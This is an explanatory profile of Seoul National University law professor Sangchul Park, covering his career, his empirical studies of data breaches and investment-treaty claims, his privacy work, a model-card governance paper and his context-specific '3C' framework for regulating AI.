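# Sangchul Park: Career, Research and Views on AI Law

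## Who is Sangchul Park, and how did he come to AI law?

Sangchul Park is an associate professor at Seoul National University School of Law. He writes on the law of data and artificial intelligence, and uses machine learning (software that picks up patterns from examples) to study law. Before becoming an academic, he practised law for about twelve years, mostly at the Seoul firm Kim & Chang.

Park's work is of interest outside South Korea mainly because of the AI Framework Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that the country enacted in January 2025. The name is also translated as the AI Basic Act. Yang (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, counted it as the second such law in the world and saw it as a blend of Europe's emphasis on basic rights and America's emphasis on industry, with somewhat more weight on industry. Park has published detailed criticism of the Act in Korean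 and English while sitting on government advisory bodies.

The Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and a first set of amendments followed on 21 July. *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (Lee, 2026), a lawyer's guide for companies, describes it as promoting the AI industry and also regulating part of it. Its duties apply to generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, and to high-impact AI, the Act's term for systems in fields such as hiring, lending and medicine that may seriously affect life, safety or basic rights. A committee of the National Assembly, the country's parliament, combined 19 bills into the Act. The Ministry of Science and ICT administers the Act and prepared the decree that fills in its details. A company that is unsure whether its system is high-impact can ask the ministry for a formal answer.

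Much of Park's disagreement with the Act is about whether AI regulation should be horizontal or context-specific. Horizontal regulation, as in the EU AI Act, imposes one set of duties on AI systems across all sectors. Context-specific regulation sets separate rules for each use of AI, usually by adapting the law of the sector concerned. For example, a horizontal law would impose much the same duties on developers of software that ranks job applicants and software that reads X-rays. Under a context-specific approach, employment and discrimination law would cover the hiring tool, medical device rules would cover the X-ray tool, and the legislature would amend each where AI creates a gap. A horizontal law leaves fewer uses uncovered, but medical devices already have a regulator, so the X-ray tool's developer may have to prove the same thing twice. Park favours the context-specific approach,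 and in 2024 he published a full scheme for it, the 3C framework (for "contextual, coherent, and commensurable").

### Twenty years in law before the professorship

Park studied law at Seoul National University from 1996 to 2001 and earned a bachelor of laws (LL.B.). South Korea had no graduate law schools at the time, so students studied law as undergraduates. They then took a national bar exam and, if they passed, spent two years at the Judicial Research and Training Institute, where the Supreme Court trained future judges, prosecutors and private lawyers together. Park trained there from 2001 to 2003 and joined the Korean bar in 2003.

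He went straight to Kim & Chang, the country's largest law firm, and stayed until 2009. According to his Seoul National University profile, he worked in the firm's technology, media and telecommunications practice. Lawyers in this field advise phone and internet companies, broadcasters and software makers on matters such as licences, network contracts and customers' personal data. Park's CV names no clients or cases, so it is hard to know how much of his work involved data rather than, say, telecoms licensing. Still, lawyers in this field would have been the first to handle disputes over personal data and online platforms.

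In 2009 he left for the University of Chicago to take an LL.M., a one-year master's degree that American law schools offer mostly to lawyers who qualified abroad. He then moved to London, where he worked as an associate at Herbert Smith, an English commercial firm, in 2010 and 2011, again in technology, media and telecommunications. After that he returned to Kim & Chang for five more years.

By the end of that second spell he had begun to teach and publish. He was an adjunct professor at Korea University Law School in 2015 and 2016. The oldest article on his latest CV, about the legal problems of cross-border e-commerce, dates from 2015.

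### AI as a research tool first

Park left legal practice in 2016 and went to Stanford for a J.S.M., a one-year master's degree that, unlike the usual LL.M., centres on a research thesis. In 2017, the year he finished, he released htm2txt, a small open-source package for the statistical language R that converts web pages to plain text. Anyone who wants to analyse court records or statutes in bulk by computer needs a tool like this to prepare the text first.

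He then returned to Chicago for the J.S.D. (2017–2020), a research doctorate in law, unlike the J.D. that most American lawyers hold. His dissertation was titled *The Application of Machine Learning to Legal Studies*. In an early 2026 version of his CV, Park lists two Chicago professors as references for the doctorate: Omri Ben-Shahar, who works on contracts and consumer protection, and Randal Picker, who works on antitrust and technology.

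Applying machine learning to legal studies roughly means treating legal texts as data. The researcher turns documents into numbers, then looks for patterns in them or trains a model on examples that people have already classified. This makes it possible to sort or compare far more cases than anyone could read. One possible use is in trademark law, where courts often have to decide whether two brand names are similar enough to confuse a buyer. Courts have mostly judged this by how the names look and sound and what they mean. In 2020, at a forum for junior scholars linked to Chicago and Tsinghua University, Park spoke on how natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, could make that test more systematic.

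AI therefore entered Park's work as a tool before it became something he wanted to regulate. His publications broadly follow this order. A Korean article from 2018 discussed using AI and other information technology to carry out the law. His 2021 work on AI in finance already addressed the regulatory questions of discrimination, the consumer's right to an explanation, and compliance with conduct rules. He began publishing steadily on how to govern AI in general only in 2023 and 2024. Alongside this work he wrote about data law, with articles on data ownership in 2018 and information security law in 2019, both from his doctoral years.

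### At Seoul National University

Seoul National University hired Park in 2020. His 2025 CV lists him as assistant professor from 2020 to 2024 and associate professor from 2024, while his 2026 CVs list only "Associate Professor 2020–". The 2025 version is almost certainly accurate. The programme for a June 2022 workshop, NAVER's *HyperscaleFAccT @ FAccT 2022* (2022), lists him as an assistant professor, and the 2026 entry probably combines his current title with the year he arrived.

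In 2025 he listed joint appointments outside the law school, in the university's Interdisciplinary Program in AI and in mathematical information science. By 2026 he had added the Interdisciplinary Program in Information Security. He also spent part of 2025 as a visiting scholar at New York University (NYU)'s Tandon School of Engineering. That same year, he gave a seminar at NYU on the use of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, in law.

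Park was working with people who build large language models five months before ChatGPT came out. The 2022 workshop took place in Seoul on 21 June at FAccT, an international conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. It covered biased data, toxic output, malicious use and intellectual property in what the organisers called hyperscale language models, among them OpenAI's GPT-3 and HyperCLOVA, a Korean model from the internet company Naver. Park was the only lawyer among the five organisers FAccT lists, and three of the others came from Naver or its European laboratory. One of the three, Jung-Woo Ha, then Naver's head of AI research, now helps to run South Korea's AI policy from the presidential council on which Park also serves.

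### The SNU AI Policy Initiative

Park's relation to the SNU AI Policy Initiative (SAPI) is harder to determine. Since 2017, the Initiative has brought together academics and practitioners to discuss AI policy, according to the Center for Trustworthy AI's *SEOUL AI POLICY CONFERENCE 2025* (2025). It also advises industry. Naver began working with it in 2018, and the *NAVER-SAPI AI REPORT* presents the company's February 2021 AI ethics principles as an outcome of that work.

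The people in charge are Park's colleagues at the law school. Seoul National University lists Yong Lim as director since 2017, and the OECD credits Lim as a co-founder. In an undated profile, the OECD names Haksoo Ko, who has written several papers with Park, as co-director.

The best evidence of Park's own involvement in SAPI comes from Sumin Yu, a doctoral student in electrical and computer engineering. Yu lists a post since August 2025 as a consultant to SAPI's AI Ethics Guideline Task Force, under Park's supervision. So Park has directed at least some of the Initiative's work. But his 2025 CV and the 2026 versions don't mention SAPI, and the university's profile of him lists no role there, so it is unconfirmed whether he holds a formal post.

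In the 2026 versions, Park does list affiliations with two other university bodies, the Artificial Intelligence Institute and the Center for Trustworthy AI. The Center brings engineers together with scholars from the humanities and social sciences. According to its *Who We Are*, it aims to move beyond abstract ethical principles to practical standards, expressed in numbers that engineers can measure. Park calls for much the same conversion in his 3C framework. The Center opened in 2022 with Ko as its first principal investigator. Ko recalls in *Initial Principal Investigator's Message* that he left soon afterwards for a three-year term as chair of the Personal Information Protection Commission, South Korea's data-protection regulator.

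The two groups overlap a good deal. They held the Seoul AI Policy Conference together in August 2025, and the Center for Trustworthy AI's *Conferences* page lists SAPI's colloquia alongside two American symposia at which Park spoke. The missing title at SAPI probably matters little to someone who wants to know whose ideas he shares and whom he works with.

### Advising the government

Park's 2025 CV lists him as a section lead on the Personal Information Protection Commission's public-private task force on AI and privacy. Ko chaired the commission at the time. Park also sat on the foreign ministry's policy advisory committee, in its section for climate, environment and science, and on the legal advisory committee of the Financial Services Commission, which oversees banks and markets. The 2026 versions of the CV keep the foreign ministry and financial posts, omit the privacy task force, and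 add a justice ministry committee that supports international legal affairs. In both years he was a director of three learned societies, which cover AI and law, distribution law, and telemedicine.

Park has sat on the global cooperation committee of the National AI Strategy Council, the presidential body that sets national AI policy, since 2025. Of his posts, this one bears most directly on AI policy. The Council began work on 8 September 2025, and its eight subcommittees and six task forces met about a hundred times in three months to draft the Council's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the national AI plan for 2026 to 2028. Regulatory reform and global initiatives are separate fields among the plan's twelve. Park's seat therefore gives him access but does not by itself give him control over the AI Framework Act. He has also tried to change the Act through other channels.

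The Council's leadership does not obviously share Park's view of the Act either. Ha, the former Naver researcher, is now its standing vice-chair. He told the Council's third plenary meeting, on 6 November 2026, that he wants every ministry to follow a common direction centred on the Act when it writes or amends its own laws, so that companies know what to expect and the public feels safe (Cho, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”*). This leaves room for sector rules, but they would follow the general law. Park would start from the particular use of AI and the law that already governs it.

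### What he has written

Park's latest CV lists 26 articles: fifteen in Korean, ten in English and one in Japanese. The earlier ones are mostly about commerce and data, including e-commerce, venture capital, de-identification (removing what links data to a person) and contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic. He then wrote about online platforms and cryptoassets. A smaller group of articles uses computational methods, most fully in a 2025 article on why foreign investors bring claims against states. The largest share is now about AI regulation. His main work on it in Korean is a three-part series in the *Seoul Law Journal*, "Legal Oversight of AI", which covers general-purpose and generative models (2024); discriminative models, which classify or score people and things (2024); and self-driving vehicles and other robots (2026). Park listed an English paper on how far the EU AI Act duplicates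 existing product rules as forthcoming in 2025 and again in early 2026, but a later 2026 version of his CV omits it from his publications and lists only the talk he gave on it.

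## What has his research on data, security and machine learning found?

In his two main empirical studies as sole author, Park tests whether legal rules do what their drafters wanted. One study covers data breaches in the United States, and the other covers foreign investors' claims against governments. He wrote most of his papers on privacy and language models with colleagues, and his contribution to the larger teams' work is sometimes unclear.

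### Data breaches in California

In *Why information security law has been ineffective in addressing security vulnerabilities* (2019), Park asked why companies that hold personal data still take too few precautions, and why breaches were getting worse despite enforcement. He studied the breach notifications that companies filed in California from 2012 to 2016, along with related court and agency records up to 2018.

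Park distinguishes between agency problems and externalities in data security. When a shop loses its customers' card numbers, the customers bear much of the loss, so the shop has too little reason to pay for security. Park treats this as an agency problem, in which a company looks after something for other people and skimps on protecting it, and the remedy is for the customers to sue. An externality is harm to people or firms outside that relationship. For example, a payment card processor with weak security can let intruders get around the defences of other firms in the same chain, and a breach at a very large data collector can damage public trust in the data infrastructure. Park would leave those cases to government regulators.

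Park argues that American law failed on both counts. Federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has "standing" (roughly, a concrete injury), and they were reluctant to find standing in data breach cases, so plaintiffs had less chance of winning and less reason to sue. Regulators pursued a few ordinary agency problems and neglected the processors and big data collectors.

The distinction is useful whether or not the law was as ineffective as the title says. Breach notifications leave out companies that avoided a breach because the threat of a lawsuit made them spend more on security. So the data can show where lawsuits and enforcement occurred, but are weaker evidence of how many breaches the law prevented.

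### How a language model turns treaties into numbers

Investment treaties usually let a foreign investor take the host government to arbitration. In one such case, Pakistan had to pay an Australian mining company $6 billion in 2019, as much as the bailout it received from the International Monetary Fund that year. Reformers have proposed treaty clauses to reduce such claims. In *From Human Mapping to Machine Embedding*, Park (2025) used 2,148 treaties and 1,060 cases filed before 2020 to study which treaty terms are associated with more or fewer claims.

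Earlier researchers mostly relied on hand coding. For UNCTAD, the UN trade and development body, coders read each treaty and answer a fixed list of questions, such as whether it sets a deadline for claims, recording each answer as a 1 or a 0. Anyone can check the codes against the treaty, but coders record only what is on the list, and two clauses with the same code may differ a good deal in wording.

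Park added a measure that covers the wording of a whole clause:

1. His code pulled three passages from each treaty: how the host state must treat investors, when it may expropriate them (take their property), and how an investor files a claim. Park then reviewed the results and corrected errors by hand.
2. An OpenAI model turned each passage into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. One can picture each list as an arrow in a space of 1,536 dimensions.
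3. The code compared each arrow with the arrow for the matching articles of the 2012 U.S. Model BIT, the American template for bilateral investment treaties. It used cosine similarity, v·w / (|v||w|), which means multiplying the two lists number by number, adding up the products and dividing by the lengths of both arrows. Two arrows that point the same way score 1.
4. Park put the three scores into a Poisson regression, a statistical model for counts, to explain how many claims investors filed under each treaty in each year from 1993 to 2019. The model also included financial crises, earlier claims and, in one version, UNCTAD's hand codes for clauses that might deter claims.

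NAFTA, the old North American trade agreement, scored 0.940 on treatment, 0.900 on expropriation and 0.875 on procedure. A lawyer can see from the last figure that NAFTA's filing rules resemble the template, but not where they depart from it, which is the method's main drawback. Hand coding is crude but points to a particular clause, while an embedding score may partly reflect drafting style.

### Which treaty terms went with more claims

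The closer a treaty's filing rules were to the American template, the more claims investors brought under it. A difference of 0.05 in the similarity score implies about twice as many claims, or about 1.6 times as many once the model includes the deterrent clauses. Park reports the first estimate as a 976,764-fold increase, which is for a move from a score of 0 to 1, far more than the gap between real treaties. A banking crisis was associated with roughly 40 to 55 per cent more claims.

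Treaties with expropriation terms closer to the template tended to have fewer claims. Those with treatment terms closer to it had either fewer claims or no clear difference. This contradicts a 2020 study by Tarald Berge, which found that the only legal terms that predicted claims were substantive duties such as fair treatment and compensation for expropriation.

The deterrent clauses had no consistent effect. Investors filed no claims in 98.1 per cent of the treaty-years, so Park also ran a zero-inflated model, which accounts separately for cases where a claim was never likely. The table gives the direction of the link in both models and marks results that were not statistically significant as "unclear".

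| Treaty term | Main model | Zero-inflated model |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty excludes government procurement | Fewer claims | Fewer claims |
| Deadline for filing a claim | Fewer claims | Fewer claims |
| Investor must choose between local courts and arbitration | Fewer claims | Fewer claims |
| General regulation does not count as expropriation | Fewer claims | Fewer claims |
| Language on corporate social responsibility | Fewer claims | Unclear |
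| Investor must try local remedies first | Unclear | Unclear |
| Treaty limits the remedies arbitrators can award | More claims | Unclear |
| Treaty excludes subsidies | More claims | More claims |
| Language on the state's right to regulate | More claims | More claims |

Excluding subsidies from a treaty is unlikely to provoke lawsuits. Countries that expect claims may be keener to add protective clauses, and Park names this reverse causality as a limitation. Overlap between clauses could also explain the result. The coefficients for subsidies and procurement are almost exactly opposite (+2.15 and −2.16), and treaties that exclude one may often exclude the other, which would make their effects hard to separate.

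The zero-inflated model also weakens the main finding. With the deterrent clauses included, the coefficient for procedure falls from about 10 to about 3 and narrowly misses significance at the 5% level (p = 0.06). The coefficient for treatment becomes positive and significant, which is closer to Berge's result than to Park's, and Park does not discuss it. He also writes that financial crises lose their explanatory power when the deterrent clauses are included, but his table shows this happening when they are left out.

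The model also has no measure of how much investment each treaty covers. American-style treaties may cover more investment, and therefore more investors who might sue. Park suggests that states interested in reform may do better to look at procedural clauses. That seems reasonable, but the study doesn't show that rewriting those clauses would reduce claims. He has published the code and data, so others can test alternatives.

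### Personal data before and during the pandemic

Park's privacy papers with Haksoo Ko analyze law and policy. *How to de-identify personal data in South Korea* (Ko and Park, 2020) traces the law up to amendments in early 2020. Before then, companies had government guidelines from 2016, under which de-identified data was not personal information, according to a note on the legal news site Mondaq.

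The amendments dealt with pseudonymised data, in which codes typically replace names and other direct identifiers. Organisations may now process such data without people's consent for statistics, scientific research and archiving. Under the statute's *Special Cases concerning Pseudonymized Information*, they must remove any information that could identify an individual before sharing the data. Ko and Park thought the EU's data protection regulation had largely inspired these changes, but they noted that Korea was unusual in having designated agencies combine pseudonymised data from different organisations. If an insurer and a hospital wanted to study the same patients, for example, an agency would match the records for them.

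COVID-19 raised a harder problem because health officials needed to find particular people quickly. Park, Choi and Ko (2020) discussed the resulting loss of privacy in a short opinion article for the medical journal *JAMA*, *Information Technology–Based Tracing Strategy in Response to COVID-19 in South Korea*. According to Mondaq's *Privacy and COVID-19 contact tracing lessons from South Korea*, which cites the article, investigators used records from phone carriers, credit card companies, public transport, immigration services, police, health insurers and hospitals.

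The authorities also published a good deal about patients. *The Korean 3T Practice*, a separate account of the country's testing, tracing and treatment, reports that they disclosed patients' age, gender, place of residence and movements, timed to the minute. In one example, a patient entered a restroom at 18:05 and left at 18:08. Patients had no say in the disclosure, and they could face legal penalties for refusing to cooperate with investigators or giving false information. The authorities left out names, but it was sometimes easy to guess who a patient was. Park and colleagues reported that members of the public "unveiled or inferred embarrassing personal details" about some patients.

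They recommended aggregated data instead of data about individuals, and argued that this would protect privacy without making the public health measures less effective. This is convincing for public warnings. People can decide whether to get tested by checking a list of places and times that combines many patients and doesn't link the places any one person visited. It is less clear how aggregation would work for contact tracing, since officials have to know who a patient is to call that patient's contacts. Park's CV lists a 2021 follow-up by the same three authors in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, whose title refers to the divergent paths of contact tracing and route disclosure.

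The government revised its guidelines several times over fears that people could identify patients, and suspended extensive tracking from April 2022, according to *Differential impacts of health systems and sociocultural environment on vulnerable populations*. It is unknown whether the *JAMA* article contributed to these changes.

### Sensitive questions and health secrets

Park's collaboration with Naver's researchers produced a paper as well as the 2022 workshop. *SQuARe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2023) presents a Korean dataset built to help language models answer sensitive questions from people who mean no harm. (The Park cited here is Joonsuk Park; Sangchul Park is tenth of the 13 authors.) The questions ask for an opinion on a divisive issue, a view on something with a clear ethical norm, or a prediction. One question was "Should you invest in Samsung?", and an acceptable answer was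 that future share prices are hard to know, so investors should be careful.

The team fed news headlines to Naver's model HyperCLOVA, which wrote questions and then acceptable and unacceptable answers to them. A filter picked out the answers that were hardest to classify, and 258 paid workers labelled the material, with three people judging each item. This produced about 49,000 sensitive questions, 42,000 acceptable answers and 46,000 unacceptable ones.

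To test the dataset, the team trained a classifier on it, had each language model write eight answers to a question and kept the one the classifier rated most acceptable. The share of unacceptable answers fell from 45.1 to 20.8 per cent for HyperCLOVA and from 22.4 to 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-3. Both models are long out of date, so these figures are now of historical interest.

The labellers often disagreed about whether an answer was acceptable. Their agreement was only 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Because a model trained on majority votes learns the majority's view, Lee and colleagues kept the individual votes in the dataset. They also warned that some of the issues were specific to Korea. They consulted experts in law and social science on the categories of question, and Park may well have contributed there, but the paper does not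 list individual contributions.

Park's CV also lists a 2025 team paper in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports*, with Y. Choi as first author, about what people disclose to language models in health contexts. It covers their awareness, the benefits they see and their privacy concerns across three countries. Park's part in this paper is also unclear.

### Why model cards are not enough

Park had a more prominent role in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). He is its corresponding author and the last of its five authors, which in computer science is usually the senior position. It is a position paper, which argues for a view, and appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

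A model card is a document developers publish with a model to describe its abilities, limits and risks. Cards matter most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The developer cannot monitor how people use the copies, and others can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, as of 11 January 2026. Almost all (99.6 per cent) had a model card, and 75.2 per cent had some safety-specific content. Only 21.2 per cent had an acceptable use policy, which lists what users may not do with the model. How well a model was documented depended on its developer, and popular models were no better documented than less popular ones.

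The survey probably overstates how many cards address safety. The team counted safety keywords, and the list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers includes any word that begins with "capabilit". A card that mentions a model's "multilingual capabilities" would therefore count as addressing those dangers. The team found 256 models in that category. The true number must be lower, which if anything strengthens the team's argument.

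The legal part of the argument is stronger. At least 61.4 per cent of the models came with permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0, which grants broad rights to use, change and share the work. A developer who adds a separate policy against, say, military use is trying to withdraw some of the rights the licence has already granted. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2 per cent of the sample, but neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. American courts have been sceptical of terms that users never had proper notice of.

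The team therefore proposes three documents that fit together:

- **A safety card** would record which other models shaped this one, for instance by generating its training data, and how it behaved when testers tried to misuse it.
- **A standard use policy** would set out the forbidden uses.
- **A revised version of the Apache licence** would include that policy, so that it binds users legally.

Omri Ben-Shahar, one of Park's doctoral references, and Carl Schneider argued in 2011 that mandatory disclosure often fails to inform the people it is meant for. Chae and colleagues reply that those failures mostly concern ordinary consumers, while model cards are meant for developers with technical knowledge. Developers may still describe their own models too favorably, but the team argues that three documents are harder to slant consistently than one, and suggests outside audits. The team concedes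 that enforcement through lawsuits will be difficult, and suggests that hosting sites could require users to acknowledge the safety terms or remove models linked to repeated misuse.

The licence might not bind someone who got a copy of the model from a third party. According to the paper, copyright probably doesn't cover model weights, since it requires a human author. Without copyright, a new licence would have to rely largely on contract, which generally binds only those who agreed to it.

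Other research from 2026 suggests that better forms will not be enough. A card can report only the tests that somebody ran, and Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, found that only one of 37 recent families of open-weight models met all four of their proposed standards for evaluation. Most met none. Restrictions on how a model may be used must also carry over to the models built from it. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) audited more than 2.1 million repositories on Hugging Face for *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*. They point out that these restrictions are voluntary disclosures, which developers must restate each time they build a new model on an old one. The safety card has the same problem, because each developer must update it by hand. Chae and colleagues' scheme may depend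 on automatic tracking, with records that software can read and pass along, but they leave this to future work.

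## What would he put in place of one law for all AI?

Park would sort AI systems by what they do to people, give each group its own regulatory aims, and use international standards to measure whether a system meets them. He calls this the 3C framework in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (Park, 2023), which he first posted in March 2023. The version published in a law journal in 2024 takes account of the final EU AI Act, the paper's main target.

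### Why he objects to uniform duties

The European Commission justified the Act by pointing to features it thought high-risk AI systems shared, such as opacity, complexity and dependence on data. Park replies that the harms differ too much for this approach to work. A rejected job applicant has reason to care that a model is opaque, but a passenger in a self-driving car mostly wants it not to crash. A law built on shared features ends up requiring self-driving lifts to be fair and transparent, and hiring software to be safe. He argues that separate rules could give people the same protection at lower cost.

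He also finds the Act's risk classes too coarse. He borrows two examples from a British government paper: software that spots superficial scratches on machinery in critical infrastructure, and a customer service chatbot for an online clothes shop. The chatbot is a poor example because customer service isn't on the Act's high-risk list, so the main duty would be to tell customers they are talking to a machine. The scratch detector might not count as high-risk either, because the Act exempts listed uses that pose no significant risk of harm, as Park notes in a footnote.

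His complaint about vague wording is stronger. Park counted 284 uses of "relevant" and 230 of "appropriate" in the Act's May 2024 text. A developer must achieve an "appropriate level" of robustness without knowing in advance how much is enough, and fines for the worst breaches can reach 7 per cent of worldwide revenue. Park draws on an argument from law and economics that precise rules take more work to write than broad standards but less to apply, so they are worth writing when people will have to apply them often.

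Finally, a horizontal law can duplicate or contradict the rules of a sector. A duty to widen access to loans, for example, could clash with rules that keep banks stable. The Act already deals with some of this by letting makers of certain regulated products include the AI paperwork in their existing procedures and by exempting others from most of its requirements. Park has tried to find out how much duplication remains in "Measuring Regulatory Overlap", a study of Annex I, the Act's list of product laws that can make an AI system high-risk. His latest CV omits the study, which does not appear to be publicly available.

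### Does compliance cost 30.5 per cent?

According to Park, the Commission estimated the cost of compliance at 30.5 per cent of investment in high-risk AI, made up of 17 per cent in direct costs and 13.5 per cent for verification. A firm might also have to spend up to €330,000 on a quality management system, the internal procedures that keep its products up to standard. Park objects that the Commission never showed that the benefits justified these costs.

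The numbers come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which the consultants Renda, Arroyo and colleagues wrote for the Commission but not on its behalf. They assumed an average AI product worth €170,000. Meeting the main requirements would cost €29,277 a year, or 17.2 per cent of that value. An outside examination would cost €16,800 to €23,000, and the 13.5 per cent figure uses the top of this range. Renda and colleagues report the two percentages separately, but Park's total combines them, adding a yearly cost to the price of a certificate.

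The 17 per cent figure is also for a firm that did none of what the law requires before it had to. Most developers already test their systems for accuracy, for instance. Renda and colleagues estimated that existing practice and experience would cut compliance costs by around 36 per cent by 2025, which would lower the figure to about 11 per cent.

CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the study, stressed this point when critics used its figures. According to its reply, *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), the total in Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* came from applying the 17 per cent to all AI spending. The Commission expected only 5 to 15 per cent of systems to count as high-risk. Park doesn't apply the figure to all AI spending, but he cites Mueller's report for the claim that the Act would cut the profits of small and medium-sized firms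 by about 40 per cent, and he doesn't mention CEPS's reply. The disputed total was still in the headline of Bonefeld's 2026 opinion piece, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*.

Renda and colleagues also left out the cost of outside legal advice, which many companies expected to need, and did not estimate the cost of delayed product launches. The Commission's official assessment left out more. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said the assessment excluded quality management systems because most companies already had them. Park therefore attributes to the Commission a cost that it chose not to count.

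So the 30.5 per cent figure, which excludes legal fees, is a high estimate for a firm starting from nothing. It is not what a typical developer should expect to pay. Park's complaint that nobody weighed the costs against a measured benefit doesn't depend on the figure.

### Five kinds of task

The 3C framework separates the learning phase, in which developers train a model, from its deployment for a particular task. Park then sorts the tasks into five categories. His paper suggests measures for three of them:

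| Category | Examples | Regulatory aims | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: acts on its surroundings | Self-driving cars, surgical robots | Safety | None given |
| Allocative: shares out scarce benefits | Hiring, admissions, credit scoring | Fairness, explainability | Equal sensitivity across groups |
| Punitive: imposes sanctions | Sentencing, fraud detection | Accuracy, explainability | High precision in every group |
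| Cognitive: recognises facts | Medical imaging, face recognition | Accuracy, robustness, privacy | Often high sensitivity in every group |
| Generative: produces content | Chatbots, image generators | Less infringement and misuse | None given |

Sensitivity is true positives / (true positives + false negatives). In hiring, it is the share of qualified applicants whom the tool selects. Precision is true positives / (true positives + false positives). In sentencing, it is the share of people labelled dangerous who are dangerous. Park wants equal sensitivity in allocation because applicants compete. Courts judge each defendant separately, so in sentencing he cares most about avoiding false accusations.

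He applies this to COMPAS, software that American courts have used to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had wrongly labelled 45 per cent of Black defendants as higher risk but only 23 per cent of white defendants. The developer answered that its labels were about equally reliable for both groups. Of the defendants labelled higher risk, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants did reoffend. Park thinks a tool that is wrong about roughly four in ten of the people it labels higher risk should not be used in criminal justice, regardless of how the groups compare.

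That verdict on COMPAS is convincing, but the test behind it is less convincing. If reoffending rates differ between two groups, a much better tool could have high precision for both and still wrongly flag one group's non-reoffenders twice as often as the other's. Park would treat this as a long-term problem, but it is odd to insist on equal error rates for decisions about jobs and not for decisions about liberty.

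Under the framework, legislation would set the aims and industry standards would supply the numbers. Park suggests starting with the work of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC and the risk framework of NIST, the American standards agency. Developers could build agreed measures into their software and check compliance as they work. He is less confident about explanations, where he concedes that a vague legal phrase may be the most detailed description possible. This concession weakens his complaint about the EU's wording.

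### A hiring tool and a self-driving car

Under the EU Act, the developer of a hiring tool has to manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documents and logs, provide for human oversight, and meet requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The tool must also pass a conformity assessment.

Park would concentrate on discrimination and explanation. Suppose 100 qualified women and 100 qualified men apply for a job, and a hiring tool shortlists 60 of the women and 80 of the men. Its sensitivity is 0.6 for women and 0.8 for men, so it fails his test. Deleting gender from the data may not help. Amazon tried this with a recruiting tool, which still marked down CVs that contained the word "women's" or named either of two women's colleges. A rejected applicant could receive a counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change that would have altered the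 result, such as one more year of experience. Park is wary of publishing the model's full parameters because applicants could game them.

The fairness test is hard to run because an employer rarely learns how well rejected applicants would have done, and so can't count the qualified people it turned away. It would need a substitute, such as past recruiters' judgments, which may contain the bias the test is meant to detect.

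Park would adapt existing vehicle safety law to self-driving cars. Companies would disclose their road tests, and each car would warn its driver when to take over and carry a recorder for crash data. Supporters of horizontal rules answer that fairness matters here, because the vision systems in self-driving cars have been less accurate at detecting pedestrians with darker skin. Park takes the problem seriously but classes these systems as cognitive AI, so he would have regulators require good detection for every group instead of balancing one group's errors against another's.

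Europe's treatment of cars is closer to Park's approach than his argument suggests, because the Act exempts road vehicles from most of its provisions and leaves them largely to vehicle law. In practice, his approach differs from the Act mainly on the hiring tool, for which he would drop any duty that isn't tied to a harm specific to hiring.

### Training data and general-purpose models

Park would give developers wide freedom to train models on existing material. He argues that training extracts knowledge and that its benefits to society outweigh its drawbacks. He would rely on American fair use, on exceptions for text and data mining (which in many countries cover only non-commercial work), and on data protection rules that allow new uses compatible with the original one. He also wants to reconsider the separate database rights that the EU and South Korea recognise.

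He is stricter about what models produce, since a generated text or picture can compete with the original. His options include takedown procedures like those for online platforms, collective licensing, and a levy to compensate rights holders. Training and output can't be entirely separated, however. Park argues that a trained model's parameters don't directly contain the expressive parts of a work, but he also cites studies in which between 0.007 and 4.85 per cent of outputs were verbatim copies, which a model could produce only if it had kept the text in some form.

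Park would not regulate general-purpose models themselves, except for national security. Export controls need a definition of what must not leave the country, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI supplied one. For other purposes he would wait for more evidence, because harm often arises only when people interact with a deployed system. Researchers at Stanford had warned that applications built on the same model would share its flaws. Park accepts that a shared model gives attackers a common target, but he isn't yet persuaded that the warning holds for bias or safety.

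He also opposes the EU's documentation duties for these models. He notes that one crawl by Common Crawl, a web archive many developers use for training, took in 3.35 billion pages in late 2023, too many to check one by one for copyrighted works. However, the Act requires only a summary. Park also cites Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument against mandatory disclosure, which he and his colleagues tried to answer in their 2026 paper on model cards. His opposition to the EU duties is compatible with that paper if licences and hosting sites enforce disclosure better than a statute would. But the paper also proposes controls on a model before anyone has chosen a use for it.

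### National institutes instead of a UN agency

When Park was writing, the UN was considering a central AI body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Park prefers a network of national AI safety institutes, the first of which Britain launched in November 2023. Each institute would test models against shared standards and accept the others' results. He expects standards to adapt faster than rigid laws, partly because they can compete.

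This fits the rest of his framework only loosely, because the institutes test advanced general-purpose models, while Park wants to regulate tasks. The institutes could gather the evidence he is waiting for, but a British test of a language model would reveal little about whether a Korean bank scores borrowers fairly. Sector regulators would still have to agree on that among themselves.

Later events have supported Park's view of the UN more than his choice of national models. In 2025 the UN set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI rather than an inspectorate. But in January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order, which Park had treated as one of the two American documents that shaped the context-specific approach.

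### Where the categories strain

If a system performs several tasks, Park would apply the rules for each one. This works if regulators can separate the tasks. In some self-driving cars, though, a single network turns camera images into steering commands, so there is no separate vision component to test.

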